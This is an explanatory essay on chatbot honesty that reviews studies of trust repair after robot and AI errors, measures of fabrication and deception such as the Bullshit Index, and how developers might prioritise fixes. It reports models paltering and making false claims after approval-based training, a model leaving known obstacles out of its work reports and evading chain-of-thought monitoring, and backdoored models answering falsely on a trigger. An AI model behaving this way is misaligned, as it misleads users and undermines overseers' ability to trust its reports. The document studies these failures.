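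Most participants agreed that Echo had lied to them, with an average rating of 5.56 out of 7. Agreement was highest, at 6.50, when Echo had celebrated and then apologised. It was only 5.05 when Echo had celebrated and then denied everything, even though those participants had heard an additional falsehood. An apology removes any doubt that Echo broke its promise on purpose, while a baffled denial leaves open the possibility that something went wrong with the game.

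The apology after the celebration comes close to a robot apologising for a lie. But a broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it, and participants couldn't know whether Echo had meant to keep its promise.

The most successful reply in this experiment was also untrue. Echo could not have pressed a wrong button, because the researchers had programmed it to freeze the participant in the third round. Sebo and colleagues warn designers that presenting a deliberate act as a mistake can mislead people about what a robot can do and is set up to do. Doing so is still tempting, because in the military game run by Kox and colleagues, too, a partner regained more trust after explaining harm as an error than as a choice.

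### Repeated mistakes

Anyone who uses a chatbot regularly will see it make more than one mistake. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to be trustworthy. Wadley reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that none of these responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes.

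The finding shows only that repair was incomplete by the third mistake, not that the third mistake is a turning point. The replies aren't clearly at fault either, since a robot that says it will do better and then makes the same kind of mistake has given people a good reason to ignore it next time. Esterwood worries more about a robot that has learned from its mistakes but that people no longer give a chance to show it. The University of Michigan School of Information also reports Robert's concern that workers may find ways around such a robot and do their own jobs worse as a result.

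*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a much fuller recovery after a single breach. In the study, 38 people played a computer game in which they fought fires with a robot that at one point refused to come and help. The robot told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. It was helping someone in both versions, and it returned after 30 seconds.

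| The robot's reply | Trust before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It has to help someone first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

These are players' average ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they trusted the robot at that moment. The explanation barely reduced the initial drop, but by the end, trust among players who received it had almost returned to its earlier level. As with Echo, measuring trust only right after the breach would have been misleading about how it changed later.

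The evidence that the explanation helped is weaker than the table suggests. Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their average scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4 without it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size.

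Several differences could account for the fuller recovery in this game than in Esterwood and Robert's experiment. The robot refused once and then worked normally, so players had time to regain trust. Webb and colleagues make this point about the earlier study, in which new violations kept occurring. Their robot also had an excellent reason for refusing, because it was saving someone's life. Few chatbots could honestly give as good a reason for inventing a reference.

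Researchers also disagree about whether a machine should blame itself. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which robots kept more trust by admitting an internal fault, such as a failed speech module, than by shifting the blame. Webb and colleagues cite a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot that had ignored a person's directions regained trust best by pointing to outside causes, and worst by admitting a failure of integrity. Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song found that self-blame worked better for humanlike agents and blaming outside causes worked better for machinelike ones. This difference between agents might explain why the other two studies conflict, but nobody has shown that it does. An honest machine can't simply choose the explanation that restores the most trust, because usually only one of them is true.

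### Which apologies people prefer from chatbots

In the study about Alice and her chatbot, Ashktorab and colleagues compared three kinds of apology:

- A rote apology was just "I'm sorry".
- An explanatory apology added how the mistake came about.
- An empathic apology acknowledged how the mistake could affect Alice, for instance by wasting her time.

Participants saw two of these at a time and chose the one they preferred, making about 440 choices for each kind of mistake.

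| Mistake | Order of preference | Which differences were statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All of them |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented reference | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies, and about half of those who chose one said they appreciated the explanation. The career advice was an exception. The chatbot's explanation there was that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data, which some participants took as an excuse. Across all three stories, participants mentioned the blaming of outside causes in 12% of their reasons for rejecting explanatory apologies.

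For the invented reference, the explanatory apology ranked first, but its lead could be due to chance. The comparison with the rote apology had a p-value of .04, and the researchers required less than about .017 because they were making three comparisons. There may still be a modest preference. People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots tended to choose empathic apologies, while those who didn't tended to choose rote ones.

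Participants chose between apologies but didn't rate their trust before and after reading them, so we can't tell whether the apologies they preferred would restore trust. The chatbot also never corrected itself without apologising, so any effect may have come entirely from the correction. Many people who chose the rote apology liked it because it was short, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that some users might have preferred no apology.

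### Why fabrication is hard to apologise for

The explanation Alice received for the booking mistake applied only to that mistake, but the explanation for the invented reference applied to all the chatbot's answers. An honest explanation of a fabrication can therefore reduce trust further, and an explanation that protected trust by suggesting a one-off glitch would probably be false.

Kim and colleagues' reasoning suggests a related difficulty in apologizing for a fabrication. An apology works best when one failure is weak evidence about ability, but one invented reference casts doubt on much else that a chatbot produces. In this respect fabrication resembles dishonesty, even to a user who is sure that the chatbot did not mean to deceive. One of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants said that making up an entire article was different from mixing up a time zone.

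Ashktorab and colleagues point out that such an apology has no human model. A person who keeps inventing things that are easy to disprove might be a pathological liar, and pathological liars typically deny it or add to the story. A chatbot admits the invention at once and offers a replacement. People have little experience of this combination and may not know what they want to hear.

They may also want something other than an apology. Alice had only the chatbot's word for the replacement reference. A link to the article would have let her check whether it was better than the first, but an apology or an explanation of how language models work would not have helped her do that.

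### Whether anything stands behind the words

The philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology, which Ashktorab and colleagues summarise in twelve features. The person apologising gets the facts right, accepts responsibility and has the standing to do so. They name the harm and the moral principle behind it, treat the victim as someone who matters morally, and commit to reform. They mean what they say and feel an appropriate emotion, such as guilt. Few real apologies have all twelve, and Smith uses the list as a benchmark rather than a definition.

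A recorded message that apologises to callers for a delay has hardly any of these features. It acknowledges the delay and reaches the right people, but it would play whether or not anyone was sorry. A chatbot's apology looks much better because the chatbot composes it for the occasion, with details about the mistake and the harm. The argument that such apologies are hollow is that the added detail changes only the wording:

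1. An apology gives people a reason to trust again because the speaker takes responsibility, regrets the wrong and intends to avoid repeating it.
2. A chatbot can produce an apology without doing any of these things.
3. Its apology therefore gives people no more reason to trust it than the recorded message does.

Some philosophers would go further and deny that the chatbot has apologised at all, since apologising requires beliefs and intentions. Ashktorab and colleagues answer that we can speak of "quasi-apologies", or suppose that users treat the words as an apology, as they might go along with a story. They need only assume that the words would be an apology if a person said them sincerely. That is a fair basis for studying how users react, but it doesn't settle whether users have any reason to accept the apology.

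Step 3 is the weak point of the argument, because an apology can be informative without regret. Suppose a chatbot apologised only after checking its answer and finding a mistake, and then used a search tool for the rest of the conversation. Its apology would be good evidence of better answers to come, even if the machine felt no regret. The company could supply other missing features, since it has the standing to accept responsibility, can change the system and can compensate someone who relied on a false answer.

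An apology from a current chatbot is often no evidence that its answer was wrong. If a chatbot apologises whenever a user complains, it will apologise for right answers as readily as for wrong ones. Ashktorab and colleagues contrast this with apologies between people, in which each side may question the other's account until they agree on what went wrong. People usually say so when they think a complaint is mistaken, which is partly why their admissions are evidence of an error.

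### Correcting its own mistake

Actions might persuade people when words don't. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared a chatbot that corrected its own mistake with one that another source corrected. They recruited 120 people, though their reported statistics imply that about 102 entered the main analysis. Each participant made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which also gave them a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the participant received a correction from a web page, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from Drew itself.

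| Source of the correction | Drop in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, as measured on a seven-point scale. But participants found Drew more trustworthy and more expert when it had corrected itself. They often said that admitting a mistake made it seem honest, or that it could evidently learn. One person who got the correction from Dr. Kerry concluded that Drew had been so friendly to hide a wish to lie. The same false claim could therefore look like an honest error or a deception, depending on who corrected it.

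Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end, and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake. The difference they found between groups therefore doesn't show whether self-correction preserved trust, restored it or only limited the loss.

The gap may have causes other than Drew admitting its mistake. Participants who got the correction from Drew spent longer with it and saw it argue competently from evidence. In the other groups, Dr. Kerry or the web page had the chance to appear knowledgeable, and participants did rate Dr. Kerry above Drew. An experiment could separate these explanations by having Drew correct somebody else's mistake in one version. If that raised Drew's ratings just as much, participants would be rewarding a display of knowledge rather than honesty.

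Drew also volunteered its correction, while Alice had to catch her chatbot's mistake herself. That difference probably matters a great deal, because a speaker who corrects an unnoticed mistake gives up a chance to get away with it, which a speaker who has been caught no longer has.

When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was near zero when the correction came from elsewhere. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport partly for this reason, though they also cite research suggesting that rapport makes people more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation.

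### Announcing an update

A developer can also tell users that it has fixed the system. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared this announcement with an apology, a denial, a promise and no message. Their 300 participants looked at pictures of either animals or shapes with an AI system that named each one. Some pictures were easy, such as a cat or a circle, so participants could see when the AI was wrong. Others showed obscure animals or made-up shapes.

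The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Participants received the message between the second and third phases. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each phase. The table shows how much each message changed the final rating compared with no message, after adjusting for earlier trust. We calculated some of these figures from the differences Pareek and colleagues report.

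| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| The model has been updated | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise to do better | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the announcement of an update reliably restored more trust than no message. An apology restored reliably more trust than a denial, but not reliably more than no message. Participants' comments help explain this ranking. Some felt that the AI regretted its mistakes, while others dismissed the apology because an AI has no feelings. Several doubted that a machine could keep a promise, but they expected a technical upgrade to work.

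Pareek and colleagues also report that trust was higher after the update announcement than in the first phase. Average ratings were higher, but the statistical tests they report compare the messages with one another, not final trust with initial trust. Unlike the other messages, the announcement also came with a six-second pause, as if an update were being installed.

In this experiment, the AI improved equally in every group, including the one that received only a promise. The extra trust came from telling people about an update, which was a verbal repair, like the apology. Sen and Lee nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that showing an improvement restores more trust than promising one.

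These results conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that a denial can help. The difference may depend on whether people witnessed the error themselves. The students had only hearsay about the accountant, so her denial might have been true. Pareek and colleagues' participants had just watched the AI call a rectangle a circle, and some thought it was being deceptive when it insisted it had been right. Echo's denial also contradicted what participants had just heard. A chatbot's false answer usually stays on the screen above its denial, so the chatbot's position is more like Echo's than the accountant's.

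### Whether the restored trust was deserved

Almost all of this research counts a reply as successful if it raises trust. But if trust rises and the machine doesn't improve, people are worse off, because they rely more on a machine that is wrong just as often. To judge an attempt to repair trust, we need to know how reliable the machine was afterwards.

In the picture experiment, the AI returned to its original accuracy, so participants had good reason to trust it as much as they had at the start. Those who received a denial or no message trusted it less than its accuracy justified. The announcement helped people only because the researchers raised the AI's accuracy at the same moment. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 20% of the time in the second phase and 80% of the time in the last. If the AI's accuracy had stayed at 20%, an equally persuasive announcement would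 have led people to make many more mistakes.

The announcement was also false, because the AI was a simulation with no model to update. The apology, the promise and the announcement did not depend on whether the system had improved, so the experiment measured how persuasive the words were, not whether people can tell if a system has really been repaired.

Self-correction has more to do with reliability, though it depends on how accurate the corrections are. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and later corrects 6 of the 10. The user is left with 4 wrong answers. If it also replaces 6 right answers with false ones, the user is back to 10 wrong answers but has seen it admit to a mistake 12 times. Drew's correction was accurate because the researchers had planned it, so participants who inferred that Drew learns from its mistakes were generalising from one scripted example.

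Showing that a machine deserves trust is hardest after a deception, because its own statements aren't enough evidence. A chatbot that lied to sell coffee could apologise, explain itself and announce an update, but all three might be further lies. Kim and colleagues suggested that researchers also test measures only organisations can take, such as new rules or an oversight committee. The coffee company, for example, could remove the instruction that favoured sales and let an outsider inspect the chatbot's records.

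A fairer test of any repair would separate the effect of saying the system has improved from the effect of improving it. Half the participants would hear that the developer had fixed the system, and half would hear nothing. In each half, the system would improve for some people and stay the same for the others. Researchers could record which later answers people checked and which they accepted. A good repair would make people rely more on the improved system without making them rely more on the unchanged one.

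## Which honesty failures developers should address first

Chatbot developers can't work on every kind of false answer at once. They might start by teaching the chatbot to decline when it has no reference to offer, or by making sure it never hides what its records contain. The priority depends on how often models fail in each way, how much harm each failure causes, and perhaps how people judge it. Here, "deception" means lies, as well as omissions and true statements that mislead someone to serve another aim, such as a sale.

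### An index of indifference to truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley try to separate errors, bullshit and lies by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and treat the probability it gives to a statement's being true as its belief, p, between 0 and 1. They then record its claim to the user, y, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index (BI) is:

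BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

In this formula, μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false. σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true. The result, r, is a correlation that is close to 1 when claims follow beliefs, close to −1 when claims systematically contradict beliefs, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

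Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and tells the user that two of them are true.

| Statements it claims are true | r | BI | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincerity |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Lying |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Indifference |

This fits Frankfurt's account quite well, since liars and honest speakers both score low on the index and differ only in the sign of r. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake also scores low. But a developer who tried only to reduce the index could end up with a model that consistently lies.

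The formula also can't produce a value for r when a model claims that every statement is true, because there is no μ₀ to compare with μ₁. Yet a salesman who says yes to every question is about as indifferent to the truth as anyone can be. Readers who doubt that models have beliefs can still use the index to check whether what a model tells users matches its answers on a multiple-choice test.

### What a shopping assistant learned from approval

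The same researchers tested how training affects a model's regard for the truth. In their 1,200 shopping scenarios, a user can see only the prices of three products and asks an AI assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. Each scenario had three versions, in which the assistant's information about the cheapest product listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. This made 3,600 scenarios.

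One study compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b.

| The feature, in the assistant's information | Said it was present, before RLHF | Said it was present, after RLHF | Reported the information correctly, before | Reported the information correctly, after |
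|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |

An assistant that says yes when a feature is unknown is fabricating, while one that says yes when the feature is listed as absent is contradicting its own information, which is closer to lying. The same training greatly increased both, so developers may be able to address both at once by changing what the training rewards.

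Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased false claims more when the truth was unknown, but this depends on the measure. The rate of false claims rose by 64 percentage points for unknown features and 56 for absent ones, and their test of the odds also supports their conclusion. In relative terms, however, the rate grew more for absent features, almost sixfold compared with fourfold for unknown ones.

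The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after training. The models' beliefs were nearly as accurate as before, but their claims no longer depended on what they believed. Users were happier, and more than 80% of replies now received the top rating.

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of bullshit hurt people's purchases. Before training, unsupported claims did about as much damage as paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering in a reply was associated with a loss of 0.89 units of benefit to the buyer, compared with 0.53 for an unsupported claim. These estimates come from a regression rather than an experiment that added paltering to only some replies, so other features of the replies may explain part of the difference.

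The shopping results probably overstate what happens elsewhere. The models were small and trained for immediate satisfaction. In the paper's broader test, with 100 kinds of AI assistant, each form of bullshit increased by only 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shopping test. A language model judged the responses in both tests. It agreed with the majority of human judges in 70–90% of cases, but the human judges often disagreed with one another.

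Another of the paper's experiments is closer to the coffee company's situation. The researchers told several larger models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Every form of bullshit became more common, and unsupported claims by GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by about 26%. Such instructions can therefore increase fabrication as well as deception.

### How often current models guess

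Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures how often they answer wrongly when they could have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Google's models guess much less, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

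The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not the share of all questions it got wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22% of all questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

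The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which falls with each wrong answer but not when a model declines to answer. If this score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 by getting about 65% right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right, about 59%, but scored 54 because it got only about 5% wrong.

These figures are weak evidence of how often the models invent things in ordinary use, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy for most models, so the test concentrates on facts they are likely to miss. That change also means the difference between GPT-5's 81% in 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may not reflect progress. Some wrong answers may also be honest errors. To find out how many were guesses, testers would have to compare each answer with the model's belief, as the Bullshit Index does.

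### Firm answers that models rate as false

Users can see how firmly a chatbot answers, but not how likely it rates the answer to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three freely downloadable models for separate ratings of how likely each answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). Another model then read the answers and the reasoning behind them, and flagged answers intended to mislead.

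Two of their three sets of questions put the models under pressure, for example through conflicting motives, without necessarily asking for falsehoods. Even with neutral instructions, between 8% and 57% of the answers were deceptive, depending on the model and the questions. In the two models that the researchers examined most closely, average belief was higher than commitment for non-deceptive answers. For deceptive answers, commitment was higher, meaning that the models offered to defend answers they rated as doubtful.

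Commitment was also easy to raise. On one set of questions, the researchers told the model Qwen to give false answers that seemed honest. Its reported commitment was 0.44 and its reported belief was 0.07. When they also asked for the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief stayed low, at about 0.05.

Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the models' reports. In 78% of the pairs, they said they would be more likely to follow the firmer answer, the one with higher commitment. That answer may also have been better argued, so the comparison doesn't show that firmness itself persuaded them.

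The low reported beliefs could help developers catch deception. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, a randomly chosen deceptive answer had a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen honest one about 72–88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a question contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models reported average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers, so this check would have caught almost none of them.

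### Why deception might come first

People may condemn deception more than fabrication and find it harder to forgive, but most of the evidence for both claims comes from people judging other people, not machines.

A better argument is that deception can spoil the tests developers use to find every other problem. Developers increasingly give models long tasks and rely on the models' own reports of what they did. They also use chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's finding that its latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

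If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of deception will be too low, and developers won't know by how much. An invented journal title is easier to deal with, because it is fake whether or not the model recognises the test.

However, a model that makes up a plausible account of which checks it ran leaves its developer as badly informed as one that conceals a failed check. This argument supports prioritizing honesty about the model's own work, whether the failure is a lie or an invention, but it doesn't make a white lie about a user's poem especially urgent to fix.

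Deception may also become more harmful as models improve. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue in *Truthful AI* (2021) that early language models' falsehoods did little damage because they served no particular purpose and were seldom both believable and important. A more capable system could choose whichever false statement best served its ends. It could also lie to customers who know little about a product and tell the truth to experts, so the people most able to expose the lie would never hear it.

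### Why fabrication might come first

One reason to address fabrication first is that it is common. The guessing rates above are high for some of the best models, while deception in ordinary work appears to be rare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's tests of an earlier model on real coding tasks from its employees. In those tests, the highest figure for misaligned behaviour, which sometimes included lying to users, was about a quarter of one percent.

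These rates aren't directly comparable, because one comes from hard factual questions and the other from everyday coding. The coding rate also leaves out any cases the testers missed. Asad and colleagues found far more deception when they put models under pressure. A chatbot with sales targets may work under conditions closer to those experiments than to everyday coding.

Fabrication is also easy to miss. Users often don't check answers, and they may keep believing bullshit even if they are warned about it later. They may not push companies to fix this either, since they prefer a doubtful answer to a refusal.

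Developers also probably know how to reduce fabrication. Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong and still answer more than half of this difficult test correctly. That doesn't show how many right answers another company would lose by making its model more cautious, but the loss can't be ruinous. There is no comparable figure yet for hidden deception, because nobody knows how much of it the tests miss.

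Developers would be mistaken to expect users to solve the problem by learning to be careful. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could say that GPT-3 was wrong often enough for most people not to trust it. But people have less reason to check a model that is usually right, so they are more likely to believe each thing it still makes up.

### A worked example

We can compare the two priorities with a simple formula. For every 1,000 answers, the cost of one kind of failure is:

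n[uh + (1 − u)t]

Here n is the number of failures and u is the share that users don't notice. Each unnoticed failure does harm h, because someone acts on a false belief. Each noticed failure causes a loss of trust t. The numbers in the table are invented, and the unit is the harm of one unnoticed fabrication.

| | Fabrication | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 answers (n) | 40 | 1 |
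| Share unnoticed (u) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Harm of each unnoticed failure (h) | 1 | 10 |
| Trust cost of each noticed failure (t) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total cost | 40 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 34 | 1 × (9.5 + 0.25) = 9.75 |

Fabrication does about three and a half times as much total damage as deception, even though each deception is ten times as bad on both counts. Deception would do more damage if 0.95h + 0.25 exceeded 34, which requires h to be above about 35.5, or if there were four deceptions in every 1,000 answers instead of one.

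The loss of trust, t, has little influence on the total. If users notice only one deception in 20, doubling t from 5 to 10 adds 0.25, and t would have to reach 490 before the total for deception exceeded the total for fabrication. The first two arguments for starting with deception are that people condemn it more and forgive it less. Both affect the total only through t, so they can't settle which failure to address first while most deceptions stay hidden.

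The harm of an unnoticed deception matters far more, and we know least about it. In the shopping experiment, paltering did 1.7 times as much damage as an unsupported claim, far less than 35 times. But a bad purchase can do only limited harm, and an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose that 499 of every 500 unnoticed deceptions each do a harm of 10, and the other one, perhaps a concealed fault in a hospital's software, does a harm of 20,000. The average is then about 50, and the expected harm of deception is 47.75.

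The formula makes two other simplifications. It treats every loss of trust as a harm, although users who trusted an unreliable chatbot too much are better off trusting it less. It also assumes that a fabrication does no harm once someone notices it, but one that a lawyer notices only in court can still do harm.

Developers also need to know how much of the total cost a given amount of work would remove. If three months of work could remove either a quarter of the fabrications or nine-tenths of the deceptions, the first would save 8.5 and the second about 8.8. Deception would then be the better problem to work on next, even though fabrication has the larger total cost.

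For a consumer chatbot that answers questions and takes no actions, we think developers should address fabrication first, based on plausible numbers. For a system that works alone for hours and then reports on the results, they should start with false or incomplete reports of its own work. Such a system has more opportunities to conceal something important, and its user may have no other source of information about what it did.

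### Whether expressing uncertainty would help

A chatbot that marks doubtful answers gives users a reason to check them. This should reduce u. It should also reduce t, because a user who was warned may lose less trust after finding a mistake. But if the chatbot hedges on correct answers, people may waste time checking those answers or ignore them.

Suppose the chatbot now hedges 100 of its 1,000 answers, including 30 of the 40 fabrications. Users miss only 30% of the hedged fabrications, and each one they notice does 0.1 units of harm by reducing trust. The 30 hedged fabrications then do 11.1 units of harm and the other ten do 8.5, so the total falls from 34 to 19.6. The chatbot has also hedged 70 correct answers. Hedging is worthwhile if each of these needless hedges does less than about 0.2 units of harm, a fifth of the harm of an unnoticed fabrication.

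If the chatbot placed its 100 hedges at random, they would cover only about four fabrications and 96 correct answers. The harm from a needless hedge would then have to be below 0.02 for the policy to do more good than harm. Most of the benefit therefore comes from identifying which answers are doubtful rather than from sounding modest.

Rewarding cautious language could produce a new kind of bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* counts "weasel words", such as vague references to what studies suggest, as one of its four main forms. If a chatbot tells the student that coffee "may" be harmless "in some cases", she learns almost nothing and can't easily show that the claim is wrong.

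Hedging is a weaker remedy for deception, because a system trying to mislead someone can choose whatever tone helps it do so. A developer could instead ask the model separately how likely each answer is to be true and show users the result. The low beliefs that Asad and colleagues found suggest this might expose some deceptive answers. The method might stop working if developers also trained the model to produce reassuring numbers.

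### Negligent falsehoods

Distinguishing a lie from a fabrication requires a judgment about what the model believed and was trying to do. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on why the system made the statement. They define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. An assessor would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the subject demands.

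They distinguish truthfulness, which means stating only what is true, from honesty, which means stating only what one believes. They give several reasons for not relying on honesty alone:

- A developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can interpret, and so escape the rule.
- A large system may have many parts, none of which states anything it believes to be false. A company can mislead the public in the same way through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be untrue.
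- Training that rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood may teach the system to believe the falsehood.

The last of these looked speculative in 2021, but the triggered models that Asad and colleagues tested are now something like an example. Training had given these models false answers, which they rated as probably true.

We can apply both standards to replies that the coffee company's chatbot might give.

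| The reply | Honesty standard | Negligent falsehood standard |
|---|---|---|
| It names a study that its records show does not exist | Fails, if an assessor can establish what the chatbot believed | Fails |
| It invents a reference without checking | Probably fails, but this is hard to prove | Fails, if it could have checked or recognised that it was guessing |
| It repeats an error from a normally reliable database | Passes | Passes |
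| It accurately cites one favourable study and leaves out ten unfavourable ones | Passes | Passes |

The standard treats the first two replies alike, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether language models can lie. It also resembles the rule that Kneer found people apply to human speakers, which requires speakers to have good reasons for a claim but not to be right.

What counts as feasible should change over time. When every model guessed, a company could say that its chatbot couldn't detect its own errors. That excuse is weaker now that some models decline most questions they can't answer, but an assessor would still have to show that a system could have detected the particular falsehood.

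The last row of the table shows the standard's main weakness. The standard covers false statements, and the student in that case has heard only true ones. Paltering, which was the most damaging form of bullshit in the shopping experiment after training, would meet the standard. So would a report that leaves out an obstacle but contains only true statements. Evans and colleagues knowingly chose the narrower target because it is easier to define and check. They suggest that users of a truthful system could ask follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would call its last statement misleading, but this helps only users who think to ask.

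An institution also has to decide which statements are likely to be false, and the paper warns that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship. This risk is smaller for invented references than for disputed questions of history or economics, so a company could start with the references.

Responsibility for the falsehood could fall on the developer rather than the chatbot if the developer built a system that guesses, or on the coffee company if it instructed the chatbot to favour sales.

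### Whether public judgment should set the order

Developers could ask people which failures they find worst and fix those first. This has some appeal because users bear the consequences, and a company might otherwise choose whatever is cheapest to fix. People may also see something that the cost formula misses. A customer who buys good coffee because of a lie has lost nothing measurable but still has a complaint, since the company manipulated the customer's own decision.

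People can react only to failures they know about. In the worked example, a company that counts only lost trust would record a loss of 6 from fabrications and 0.25 from deceptions. It could reduce both numbers to zero by making every failure impossible to notice, which would leave its users worse off. Surveys that tell people about a hidden lie avoid this problem, but sales figures and complaints don't.

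People's judgments also depend on when researchers ask for them. The shopping assistant's training in effect prioritized whatever users approved of, which produced satisfied users and false claims. The same people might have given very different ratings after the phone arrived without 5G. Ratings would be a better guide if users gave them only after learning whether the answer was true, though this takes longer and is impossible for many questions.

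People's condemnation also doesn't closely track deception, since many approved of the robot's lie to Maria about her dead husband. They may well be right, but they knew that the lie had a kind purpose. If a rule let machines lie whenever the purpose seemed kind, the machine or its maker would decide which purposes qualified.

Public judgment is more useful for questions about values than for empirical ones. People can say whether a favourable selection of facts is misleading, how many needless hedges they would put up with to avoid one made-up claim, and whether a kind lie is acceptable in dementia care. Developers need to measure how often a model fails, how many failures go unnoticed and what those failures lead to, because strong feelings about lying don't answer these questions.

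### What Anthropic and OpenAI count as honesty

Both companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which treats honesty as several related properties. Truthfulness means asserting only what the model believes to be true. Calibration means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Non-deception means not creating false impressions, including through misleading framing.

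Evans and colleagues would call the first of these honesty, because it concerns what the model believes and not what is true. Anthropic's definition is broader than their negligent falsehood standard in another respect, since a misleading selection of true facts would violate non-deception. Making up a reference would violate calibration. Anthropic's definition therefore covers both guessing and deceiving, but the 50% rate for Claude Opus 5.5, a different model, suggests that a rule against guessing doesn't eliminate guessing.

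OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats hallucinations and deception separately, with one chapter on hallucinations and another on alignment that includes tests of deceptive interactions with users. One of those tests involves a broken search tool. A model that made up results after the tool failed would be both fabricating and concealing the failure, so the two categories still overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) adds a section on "blocker deception", which apparently concerns the unreported obstacles that Mowshowitz mentions.

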